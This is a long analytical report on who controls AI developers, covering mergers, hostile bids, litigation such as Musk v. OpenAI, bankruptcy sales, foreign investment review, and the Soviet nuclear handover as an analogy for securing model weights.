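Competition authorities tried to treat such deals as mergers. Britain's regulator decided that it could review the Inflection deal because the company's team and know-how amounted to a business. It approved the deal in September 2024 because Inflection was too weak a competitor to matter much. Germany's authority also considered the deal a merger, but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission dropped its case after a court limited its power to examine mergers below national thresholds. In the United States, the Justice Department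 reportedly began to examine Google's deal with Character.AI in 2025.

All these authorities assessed whether a deal would weaken competition. A deal that put an AGI team under a careless owner could pass that test if several rivals remained. Governments can sometimes block a foreign purchase on security grounds, but an American company that hires an American team may face no such review.

### How xAI joined X and SpaceX

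Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, bought his social network X in March 2025, paying entirely in shares. Fortune (2026) gives the price as $33 billion, while IFR gives it as $45 billion, which includes about $12 billion of X's debt. In February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI.

SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus for its first public sale of shares, gives the effective dates of the two mergers as 28 March 2025 and 2 February 2026. It describes both as transactions "between entities under common control" and restates SpaceX's past accounts as if the companies had belonged together throughout. On this view, control of xAI never changed hands, because Musk had it before and after each merger.

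The mergers changed who paid for xAI. It had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). SpaceX was making about $8 billion a year in profit, IFR reports, and could also spend the proceeds of its share sale on AI data centres.

The deal valued SpaceX at about $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to domain-b's *SpaceX Acquires xAI in Record-Setting $1.25 Trillion Deal*. Investors in xAI received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each of their own, which gave them about a fifth of the combined company. If xAI was really worth $150 billion, the combined company would have been worth $1,150 billion and their fifth $230 billion, so they would have gained $80 billion at the expense of SpaceX's existing shareholders.

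A public company would normally have asked independent directors to check such a price. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX-xAI Merger* (2026) lists the usual safeguards when one person controls both sides: a special committee, outside advisers, an opinion on whether the price is fair, a shareholder vote and full disclosure. Musk could avoid much of this because both companies were private. They did use separate law firms (Berg, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*, 2026), but lawyers take instructions from the people who run their client.

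Outsiders owned parts of both companies. Investors in xAI included Nvidia, Fidelity and the Qatar Investment Authority, and Tesla had invested $2 billion in it weeks before the merger. These outside shareholders could complain or perhaps sue over the price, but they could not outvote Musk.

Objecting to a future deal may be harder still. SpaceX's bylaws as a listed company let shareholders sue on its behalf only if they hold 3 per cent of its shares, a stake worth $37.5 billion at the merger's valuation of $1.25 trillion. Under Texas law, anyone who challenges a deal in which a director has a personal interest must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct or something similarly serious. Musk controls the election of most of the board, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#1* (2026). In a letter to the company, the Council of Institutional Investors objected that his extra votes have no expiry date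 and end only when he transfers the shares (CII 2026).

Even under Musk's control, xAI lost most of its co-founders in February and March 2026, according to an investors' letter described in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Musk said he was rebuilding the company.

xAI had begun in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of Anthropic's legal form. It gave up that status by May 2024, before either merger, so the mergers did not cause the change. Its owners could drop the commitment because no outsider's consent was necessary. The company's safety promises were voluntary as well. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and planned to update it within three months, but the new version did not appear until August. xAI is now a limited liability company. Nevada records name SpaceX as its managing member, according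 to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Merges SpaceX and xAI in Deal Valued at $1.25 Trillion*, so it needs no board of its own to approve a change of policy.

### What makes independence last

The hospitals that used Streams were better protected than DeepMind's founders in one respect. They were separate organisations with their own contracts, so they could refuse Google without putting jobs or their main source of money at risk. An independent shareholder can protect a whole company in a similar way. When the Canadian company Thomson bought the news agency Reuters in 2008, a body of trustees held a special share that could outvote all the others to prevent a takeover. The trustees normally let nobody own 15 per cent or more of the company. They made an exception for the Thomson family, but the new owners had to accept the agency's principles of independence, and the trustees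 kept their special share.

Unlike Reuters, however, DeepMind could not cover its own costs. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million and still lost £282 million, by Hodson's figures, so leaving Alphabet would have required roughly £336 million a year from somebody else. Its main bargaining strength was its staff, many of whom felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google. That strength faded as colleagues left and Hassabis withdrew from daily management. A frontier laboratory today needs far more computing, so even a perfectly drafted veto might be useless if the buyer could respond by cutting the budget. The veto would be more useful if the buyer also had to supply a fixed amount of money and computing for several years.

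Making a lab independent of its buyer can entrench the people who control the lab. If the Ethics Board had worked as Hodson's source described, the founders and a few unnamed colleagues would have controlled DeepMind's AGI, and neither Google's shareholders nor any electorate could have removed them. Trustees with published names, limited terms and no personal stake would reduce that risk, as long as someone other than the founders or the buyer appointed them.

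## Hostile bids and court fights for control of technology companies

DeepMind and WhatsApp changed hands because their founders agreed to sell. A hostile bid, by contrast, is an attempt to buy control of a company against its board's wishes. It can succeed because directors usually own little of the company they run, so a bidder can make an offer directly to the shareholders.

### Two ways round a board

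In a tender offer, the bidder publicly offers to buy shareholders' shares, usually at well above the market price and only if enough of them accept. American rules require the offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, so a company without defences could change hands in about a month. In a proxy contest, the bidder asks shareholders to elect its own candidates as directors, who can then approve the sale. Bidders often try both at once.

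Many of the shareholders who decide the outcome of a hostile bid bought their shares after it was announced. When a bid becomes public, the share price rises towards the offer, and long-term holders sell to funds that specialise in takeovers. These funds profit if the deal goes through, and have little reason to ask what the new owner would do with the company's AI.

### Pills, staggered boards and controlling blocks

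A poison pill lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a limit, often between 10 and 20 per cent. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $10 each, and a bidder with 20 million of them crosses the limit. The other shareholders can then buy one new share for $5 for each of the 80 million shares they hold. If they all do, they pay the company $400 million, and it now has 180 million shares worth $1.4 billion, or $7.78 each. The bidder's stake falls from 20 to 11.1 per cent, and its value from $200 million to $156 million. The other shareholders gain the $44 million that the bidder loses. Real pills usually let shareholders buy several new shares for each one they hold, so the bidder loses much more.

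A board can adopt a poison pill in a day without asking shareholders, and can cancel it just as fast. The bidder's best hope is therefore to replace the directors with people who will cancel it. A staggered board makes that slow. If three of nine seats come up each year, a bidder who starts just after the annual meeting in May 2027 can win three seats in May 2028 and a majority only in May 2029. The bidder has to keep the money available for those two years, which is long enough for an AI developer to replace its models several times. Anthropic will have a staggered board once most of its founders have left.

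*The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian, 2002) examines hostile bids for American companies between 1996 and 2000. A staggered board that a bidder could not bypass raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34 to 61 per cent. No bidder in the study gained control of such a board by winning two elections in a row.

A shareholder or group with more than half the votes needs neither defence. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta can simply decline to sell.

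### What Delaware law asks of directors

Directors who resist a bid have a conflict of interest, since they may lose their posts if it succeeds. In *Unocal* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court therefore required them to show that they had reasonable grounds for seeing the bid as a threat to the company, and that their response was proportionate to that threat. They may not make a takeover impossible or coerce shareholders into accepting the board's own plan. In *Revlon* (1986), the court added that once directors decide to sell control for cash, they must seek the best price they can reasonably get.

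These rules leave directors a lot of discretion. In 2010 Air Products bid for Airgas, another supplier of industrial gases, which had both a pill and a staggered board. Air Products won three of the nine seats, but its nominees agreed with the other directors that its offer of $70 a share was too low. In February 2011, a year after the bid became public, a Delaware judge allowed the board to keep the pill, and Air Products gave up. Air Liquide agreed to pay $143 a share for Airgas in 2015. Share prices in general had risen a good deal by then, but the directors had probably been right that $70 was too low.

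The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh its purpose as well as the price when they consider a takeover bid. This probably allows them to reject the highest bidder, although courts have hardly tested whether it does.

### Twitter in 2022

Elon Musk's stake in Twitter passed 5 per cent in mid-March 2022. The rules gave him ten days to disclose this, but he took 21, and by then he held 9.2 per cent. He accepted a board seat, changed his mind, and on 14 April offered $54.20 a share for the whole company, or about $44 billion.

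Twitter's board adopted a poison pill with a 15 per cent ownership limit the day after Musk announced his bid. Ten days later, after Musk had lined up the money and begun to talk of a tender offer, the directors agreed to sell at his original price. The pill forced Musk to deal with the board but did not prevent the takeover.

Technology shares then fell, and in July Musk announced that he was withdrawing, mainly because he said Twitter had understated its number of fake accounts. Twitter, whose directors had tried to stop him in April, sued in Delaware to make him complete the purchase. The directors' two positions were consistent because, in a sale for cash, their duty concerned the price and not what the buyer would do with the site. Musk gave in about two weeks before the trial and took over on 27 October.

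After buying Twitter, Musk immediately dismissed its top executives and became its only director. Within about a week, he had cut roughly half of its 7,500 staff. In November, he restored Donald Trump's account and stopped enforcing the rule against misleading claims about covid-19. The sale agreement did not prevent any of these changes.

Some former shareholders who accused Musk of manipulating the share price before the takeover later won a jury verdict. A judge mostly upheld the verdict and Musk appealed, according to Mealey's *Elon Musk Appeals Order Mostly Upholding Verdict In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (2026). If the investors win the appeal, they will receive damages, but Musk will keep the company.

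### The $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI's assets

On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion in cash for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The offer ran until 10 May, and the bidders asked to inspect OpenAI's facilities, books and records (Mathews, 2025, *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI*). Because Musk also ran xAI, the inspection would have given a rival a great deal of information about OpenAI even if the bid failed.

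Only the nonprofit's directors could accept the bid, because a nonprofit has no shareholders. Microsoft and other investors held claims on the profits of a subsidiary, but they could not vote for the nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors. A tender offer and a proxy contest were therefore both impossible.

OpenAI's directors unanimously rejected the Musk-led offer on 14 February. Their letter, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Formally Rejects Buyout Offer*, said the proposal was not in the interests of OpenAI's mission and was "not a bid at all", because Musk's lawyers had added new conditions in court. Musk had told the court he would withdraw the offer if the board gave up its plan to restructure the company, according to AFP's *OpenAI board rejects Elon Musk-led buyout offer* (2025). The directors' duty was to the mission, so they could refuse at almost any price.

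OpenAI's board could not entirely ignore the price of the bid. Under OpenAI's plan at the time, its business would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would give up control of it in exchange for shares. Charity law required those shares to be fair payment for that control. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2025), thought the board was on solid ground in refusing, but still had to consider what the bid meant for the value of the nonprofit's assets.

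Investors were then discussing a value of up to $300 billion for OpenAI as a whole, and Musk's bid of $97.4 billion was 32 per cent of that. If OpenAI had planned to give the nonprofit 20 per cent, worth $60 billion, matching the bid would have taken another 12 percentage points from the investors and staff. The bid could therefore cost OpenAI's backers money even though it had no chance of succeeding.

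OpenAI argued in a counterclaim that Musk's bid was a sham meant to stop its restructuring. It said he had based the price on the name of 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk in legal dispute over ChatGPT maker's business ambitions*. In August 2025 the judge allowed the counterclaim to proceed without deciding whether it was true, BNN Bloomberg reports. Musk's offer to withdraw the bid suggests that he cared at least as much about stopping the restructuring as about owning OpenAI. But he may have wanted both, since the two aims are compatible and he had wanted control before.

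### Who controls OpenAI since October 2025

In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control. It completed a different restructuring on 28 October. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares in place of the old capped claims on profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and staff and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

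The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the $500 billion valuation OpenAI used. That was more than Musk had offered, but a smaller share of the company than his offer implied in February. It is hard to say how much his bid contributed to the size of the stake, because OpenAI's value had risen since then, the attorneys general were pressing for good terms, and the Foundation was no longer selling its control.

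The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its power to appoint every director and remove them at any time. That power does not depend on the size of its stake, which new share issues have reduced to between 22 and 23 per cent. The Foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model, and the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety.

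The Foundation's directors still choose their successors, and at the start nearly all of them also sat on the company's board. Nobody outside can vote them out. The two attorneys general can take them to court if they neglect the charity's purpose, but only for serious misconduct, not for poor judgement.

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for an initial public offering, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Going public would make a tender offer possible, but a buyer who acquired every share the Foundation does not own would still have no right to appoint directors. Those shares, roughly three-quarters of the company, would cost about $600 billion at the $800 billion valuation that Musk's side gave during the trial.

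### Musk v. OpenAI

Someone who cannot buy control or win a vote may still ask a court to undo the arrangement. Musk sued OpenAI in a California court in February 2024, dropped the case, and sued again in federal court that August. In March 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued.

AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records that Musk had dropped his fraud accusations by the time of the trial in Oakland in April 2026, leaving two main claims. The first was breach of charitable trust. Musk said he had given $38 million to a charity, and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had turned it into a business. The second was unjust enrichment, meaning that the two men had profited unfairly from this. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. Musk asked the court to award up to $134 billion to the nonprofit and to remove both men, so a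 victory could have changed who ran OpenAI without anyone buying a share.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, had represented Twitter when it sued Musk in 2022 (Bloomberg, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*). Savitt used Musk's 2025 bid for OpenAI against him. Musk had bid with profit-making investors, which implied that he would have run OpenAI for profit himself (The Mendocino Voice).

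The nine jurors never reached those questions because they found on 18 May, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains the dispute over dates. The charitable trust claim had a three-year limit, which ran back from August 2024, when Musk sued, to August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up its profit-making arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed the caps on profits. The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims.

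Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026). The judge suggested that Musk would struggle because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact and she saw substantial evidence for this one (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase of the case, on competition law (Swift, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, 2026).

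The verdict therefore left control of OpenAI unchanged for a reason unrelated to whether the company had kept its promises. Time limits are still useful, because investors and staff could hardly commit to a company if a former founder might overturn its structure ten years later.

### Whether takeovers put better people in charge

The legal scholar Henry Manne set out the usual defence of hostile bids in 1965. Suppose a company would be worth $100 billion if it were run well but trades at $70 billion because it is run badly. A bidder can pay $85 billion for it and replace its managers. The bidder and the old shareholders each gain $15 billion. Managers at other companies notice and work harder to keep their own share prices up.

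In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003) compared American companies before and after their states passed laws that made takeovers harder. They found that protected managers paid higher wages, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and that productivity fell.

Later evidence on staggered boards is mixed. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe (2017) followed the same companies over several decades and found that a staggered board tended to raise the value of those that invested heavily in research. They suggest that partners and staff commit more to a company that nobody can suddenly buy. Yakov Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon (2018) re-examined the question and found no significant effect on value on average. Companies choose their own defences, so it is hard to separate the effect of a defence from the traits of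 the companies that adopt it.

All these studies measure success by productivity or shareholder value, which are poor tests for AGI because delaying a release for safety tests can look like waste on either one. Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in 1988 that some of the gains from hostile takeovers come from breaking promises that the old managers never put into a contract. Many of an AI company's safety commitments are also promises that are not in a contract.

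Manne's argument also assumes that the bidder wants profit. A bidder who wants power for its own sake can outbid those who don't, even if he would manage the company no better. Musk's co-founders at OpenAI feared something like this in 2017. According to the counterclaim by OpenAI (2025), he demanded a majority of the shares and board seats, and the post of chief executive, in the for-profit company they were planning. Ilya Sutskever replied that they should not build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. The filing is one side's account, though it quotes the emails. Musk testified that his co-founders had refused him a fair share.

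No one can now buy control of OpenAI or Anthropic with wealth alone. A government may also block a purchase that company law would allow, as the United States did when Broadcom bid for the chipmaker Qualcomm. These defences can keep out a reckless billionaire, but they also protect incumbent leaders who are reckless themselves. A rich person who is kept out can still build a competitor, as Musk did with xAI.

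A company could limit how many votes any one holder may cast, while letting dispersed shareholders replace the directors at a single annual meeting. Nobody could then buy control outright, but bad managers could still lose their jobs. The weakness is that those shareholders would probably judge the managers by the share price.

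## When the company goes bankrupt or the state breaks up

Special voting shares can stop a bidder from taking over an AI company, but they offer little protection against creditors. If the company can't pay its debts, a bankruptcy court may let creditors take it over or sell its model weights to someone else. No such court exists for states. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its successor states had to bargain over who would keep its nuclear weapons.

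### How an American bankruptcy works

Most large American companies in financial trouble use Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets them continue operating while they deal with their debts. A case usually has five stages:

1. The company's board files a petition with a federal court. Managers normally stay in charge, but the judge can replace them with a trustee if there is fraud or gross mismanagement.
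2. Creditors must immediately stop suing the company, collecting debts and seizing property. Regulators can still enforce safety laws. The company may drop contracts it no longer wants, which leaves the supplier with a claim for damages.
3. The company either reorganises, often by giving creditors new shares in place of their debts, or sells its assets, usually at auction.
4. Creditors vote on a reorganisation in separate classes. A class accepts if more than half of those voting agree and they hold at least two-thirds of the debt voted. An auction needs no such vote, but the judge checks that the company had a good business reason to sell, gave proper notice and got a fair price.
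5. Lenders with collateral are paid first, out of that collateral. Next come the costs of the bankruptcy and some wages and taxes, then suppliers and other ordinary creditors, and finally shareholders.

Suppose an AI company owes $40 billion to lenders with collateral, $2 billion in costs, wages and taxes, and $100 billion to suppliers. If a buyer pays $90 billion for everything, the suppliers share the remaining $48 billion, or 48 cents for each dollar owed, and the shareholders get nothing. If the judge prefers a more careful buyer who offers $80 billion, the public may benefit from the extra care, but the suppliers get $10 billion less, or 38 cents for each dollar owed.

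### The sale of 23andMe

No court has yet sold a leading AI developer's weights in a bankruptcy. The closest case is probably 23andMe's. The DNA-testing company, which had about 13 million customers, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, partly because of legal claims over a 2023 data breach in which hackers obtained the personal data of about 7 million people. Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri explained why he approved the company's sale in his *Memorandum Opinion*.

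The auction opened at $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won with $256 million, ahead of a new nonprofit, TTAM Research Institute, which bid $146 million. Anne Wojcicki, the co-founder and former chief executive of 23andMe, had created TTAM to buy the company, and she and her affiliates financed it. TTAM then offered $305 million. Walsh allowed another round, and Regeneron did not bid again.

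More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, mostly on privacy grounds. Many settled or stopped opposing it, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to argue that their laws required each customer's separate consent before the company could transfer genetic data. The parties had agreed to involve a privacy ombudsman, who also recommended asking customers for consent.

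23andMe avoided this requirement by putting the data into a new subsidiary and selling the subsidiary's shares to TTAM. Walsh held that moving data between companies in the same group to keep the business running did not require new consent, and that none of the states' laws restricted who could own the shares. On 27 June 2025 he approved the sale, which he said involved customer data "only in a technical sense". A lawyer for Oregon told Michigan Public (2025) that the outcome would satisfy the states' concerns. California appealed, but a district judge let the sale go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal*.

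Besides the price, Walsh considered that TTAM would keep the same staff and privacy policy, let customers delete their data, and accept limits on reselling the business. But the nonprofit was also the highest bidder, so he never had to choose between a public purpose and more money for creditors. He acknowledged that no court could guarantee the data's safety after the sale.

The bankruptcy left Wojcicki's control of 23andMe more secure. She had wanted to take the company private, but a committee of directors found none of the offers it received workable. After the bankruptcy, she ran the business through a nonprofit with no shareholders and three directors, including herself.

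### What a judge could consider when selling a model

23andMe had argued that bankruptcy law allowed it to ignore state limits on selling personal data. Walsh disagreed, pointing out that a bankrupt company must still obey the laws on selling firearms, bald eagles and human organs. By the same reasoning, a law that required a licence to own advanced model weights would bind a bankrupt developer and anyone who bought from it. The law would need to cover changes of ownership as well as transfers of the weights. Otherwise the developer could sell a subsidiary, as 23andMe did.

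Without such a law, the judge would have few grounds for rejecting the highest bidder. The Bankruptcy Code has a rule for personal information, which can require an ombudsman. In an AI developer's bankruptcy, this rule might cover users' conversations but not the model. The government could object on security grounds, and foreign investment review might stop a foreign buyer, but an American buyer with a reckless plan for the model could be eligible.

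Public purpose counts for more when the bankrupt organisation is a nonprofit, because nonprofits in bankruptcy must still follow the ordinary law on how they transfer property. In 1997 a federal court in New Jersey let a nonprofit hospital group choose a lower bid, partly because of its charitable mission. That precedent would help the OpenAI Foundation more than the for-profit company it controls.

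Public benefit corporations are also for-profit companies, and courts have not settled whether one may accept less money in bankruptcy to serve its purpose. Anthropic's purpose, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". This purpose binds Anthropic's directors but would not bind a company that bought only the weights. In a reorganisation, by contrast, the judge must find that the choice of new directors is consistent with public policy, so the judge has at least some room to consider who would control the model.

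Selling weights also raises a problem that selling a DNA-testing business does not, because weights can be copied. Suppose one bidder offers $50 billion for the only copy of a model, while six others would each pay $12 billion for a copy. Creditors would prefer to sell six copies, which would raise $72 billion, but six organisations would then control the model instead of one. A judge who considered only price would have no reason to refuse the sale.

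### FTX's stake in Anthropic

A stake in Anthropic has already been sold in the bankruptcy of one of its investors, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX paid $500 million in 2021 for 13.56 per cent of Anthropic and collapsed the following year. By 2024, later fundraising had diluted the stake to 7.84 per cent, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Approves FTX Proposal to Sell Stake in Anthropic*.

A group of FTX's customers opposed the sale of its Anthropic shares. Reuters' *Crypto exchange FTX to sell shares in AI startup Anthropic* (2024) reports that a Delaware judge approved the sale in February 2024, after FTX reached a compromise with the customers. FTX had argued to the court that shares in young AI companies were volatile and that it might have to act quickly while demand was high, according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*.

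The estate sold the stake in two parts, both at $30 a share. Two dozen buyers took the first 29.5 million shares for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The largest buyer, the Abu Dhabi company ATIC Third International Investment, paid $500 million for 16.6 million shares. The trading firm Jane Street spent $100 million. About two months later, the estate sold the remaining 15 million shares for $452 million. Bitcoinist reports that the venture capital fund G Squared was the top buyer in that round and that total proceeds were about $1.3 billion.

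CNBC reported in March 2024 that the shares carried no voting rights, so the buyers gained no say in how Anthropic developed or used its models. It also reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. Anthropic could do this screening, which a judge might not have done, because it was still solvent. If a developer were bankrupt, its creditors would press it to accept any lawful buyer.

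At that price, all of Anthropic was worth about $17 billion. In October 2026, before the company listed, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gave an expected value of $1.8 to $2.0 trillion, more than a hundred times as much. FTX's estate was right that prices could change quickly, but it sold long before most of the rise. An estate with a controlling stake in an AI developer would face the same pressure to sell early, and would be selling control as well as a share of the profits.

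### How exposed Anthropic is

AI developers have to reserve computing power years before they know how much customers will pay for it. By 10 November 2026, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the year after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

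Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, while Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand. Tully expected the share sale to add about $100 billion. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, but it made a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing and the cost of matching employees' donations.

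By a rough calculation, Anthropic could be in danger if its revenue stopped growing or fell. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, the company would take in about $288 billion. Adding $122 billion in cash and $100 billion from the share sale would give it $510 billion. After meeting the $452 billion of commitments, it would have $58 billion left for more than four years of salaries and all other costs. If a price war halved its revenue, it would be about $86 billion short of its commitments, even before paying those other costs. Neither case would apply if revenue kept growing, and new loans or shares could cover some of the shortfall.

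Customers could leave faster than Anthropic could cut its costs. Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of the $630 billion in its main computing contracts, by Tully's count. About four-fifths of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June 2026, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for demand near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which, taken literally, leaves about a one in ten chance that demand will fall below the plan.

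If Anthropic went bankrupt, its largest creditors would probably include its suppliers Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. Google and SpaceX build competing models, and might rather have a licence to Anthropic's weights, or shares in the reorganised company, than partial repayment in cash. A supplier that held more than a third of the debt in its class could block a reorganisation by itself.

A bankruptcy reorganisation that gave Anthropic to its creditors would normally cancel the old shares. The founders could lose their 50.1 per cent of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could lose its right to choose most of the board, even if neither had done anything wrong. Rebuilding that structure would also be hard, because the Bankruptcy Code requires a reorganised company's charter to ban non-voting shares and distribute voting power appropriately. But suppliers who depend on Anthropic's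 payments have good reason to renegotiate before it goes bankrupt.

### The Soviet Union's nuclear weapons

On 25 December 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev resigned as Soviet president and passed control of the nuclear launch system to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin. Most Soviet nuclear weapons were in Russia, but thousands were elsewhere. The long-range ones outside Russia were in three other new states:

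| State | Long-range warheads (approximate) | Last warhead left |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,900 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,400 | April 1995 |
| Belarus | 80 | November 1996 |

On paper, Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, but it could not launch the weapons in its possession because Moscow controlled the codes. In December 1991, the new states agreed that Russia's president would use the weapons only with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Those three leaders could not block a launch remotely, although troops loyal to them might have obstructed one from their own territory. Ukraine could have tried to bypass the code locks, which some experts thought would take a year or more, but it would also have needed its own factories to maintain the warheads.

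Russia moved the short-range weapons first, because they were the easiest to steal, and finished by May 1992. That month, the three other states promised to give up their long-range weapons as well. Ukraine's parliament held out for compensation and security guarantees. Under a deal in January 1994, Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in return for the warheads, and the United States provided aid. In December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders.

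This was an orderly succession by most standards. One state inherited the weapons, the others received something in return, and nobody is known to have stolen a warhead. But Russia broke its promise by annexing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Because of this, a country asked to hand over an AGI would probably want more than a written assurance.

### Why weights would be harder to recover

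The Soviet handover could stretch over more than four years because warheads stay where they are until somebody moves them. Officials could count them when they left Ukraine and again when they arrived in Russia. A model with five trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up five terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If a breakaway region returned its copy, the central government could not reliably check whether the region had kept another.

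Counting was imperfect even for nuclear material. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about two dozen bombs, out of a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan. Western governments also worried that unpaid scientists would sell their knowledge, so they funded a centre in Moscow that paid them to do civilian research. A bankrupt AI company would face the same risk from its engineers and security staff, who might go unpaid or expect to lose their jobs. Its creditors would have a reason to keep paying them, since a stolen copy of its AI would lower buyers' offers, but that reason would disappear once the sale closed.

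A developer could imitate the Soviet system of launch codes by encrypting the weights so that they run only on approved computers, with the keys held elsewhere. A region that seized a data centre would then have the weights but be unable to run them, just as Ukraine had Soviet warheads but could not launch them. This works only if no unencrypted copy exists and somebody trustworthy still holds the keys after the break-up. Yeltsin took over the Soviet codes on the day Gorbachev resigned. If two governments had claimed to be the Soviet Union's successor, the officers in charge of the codes would have had to choose between them.

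An AGI can also be controlled through the chips it runs on. Running one for a whole country would take many advanced chips, which inspectors can count and which are hard to make in secret. A new state that inherited the weights but few chips could do much less with the AGI than one that also inherited the data centres, unless it could rent computing power abroad.

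## Foreign investment review and forced sales of technology companies

A government can block the sale of an AI developer to a foreign bidder, even after a bankruptcy judge has accepted the bid as the highest. It can also force a foreign owner to sell a company it has held for years. U.S. cases go to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of nine departments and offices led by the Treasury secretary.

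### How an American review works

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of an American business, as well as smaller foreign stakes in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Terms.Law's *CFIUS at a Glance* lists what makes such a stake reviewable, including a board seat and access to important unpublished information. The Abu Dhabi company that bought Anthropic shares from FTX's estate received no voting rights, and the committee usually doesn't review passive stakes like that.

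According to CFIUS, a review has up to five steps:

1. The parties decide whether to notify the committee. They must do so for some deals involving critical technology, and when a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in certain businesses.
2. They can file a short declaration, which the committee assesses within 30 days. It cleared 91 of 116 declarations in 2024, by Dechert's count in *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026).
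3. A full notice starts a review of up to 45 days. The committee can then investigate for another 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances.
4. If the committee finds a risk that no other law adequately covers, it can negotiate or impose conditions, such as keeping data in the United States. It can also refer the deal to the president.
5. The president has 15 days to decide, and can block the deal or order the buyer to sell what it has already bought. The law requires "credible evidence" of a threat to national security, as Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* explains.

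Clearance protects the parties from a second review except in limited circumstances, such as when they gave false information. If the parties did not notify the committee of a deal, it can open a review on its own initiative, as Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026) notes. The committee cannot review acquisitions by a purely American buyer.

### What a court can check

The law bars courts from reviewing the president's decision that a deal threatens national security, but they can still consider whether the government treated the buyer fairly. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States stopped construction, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects.

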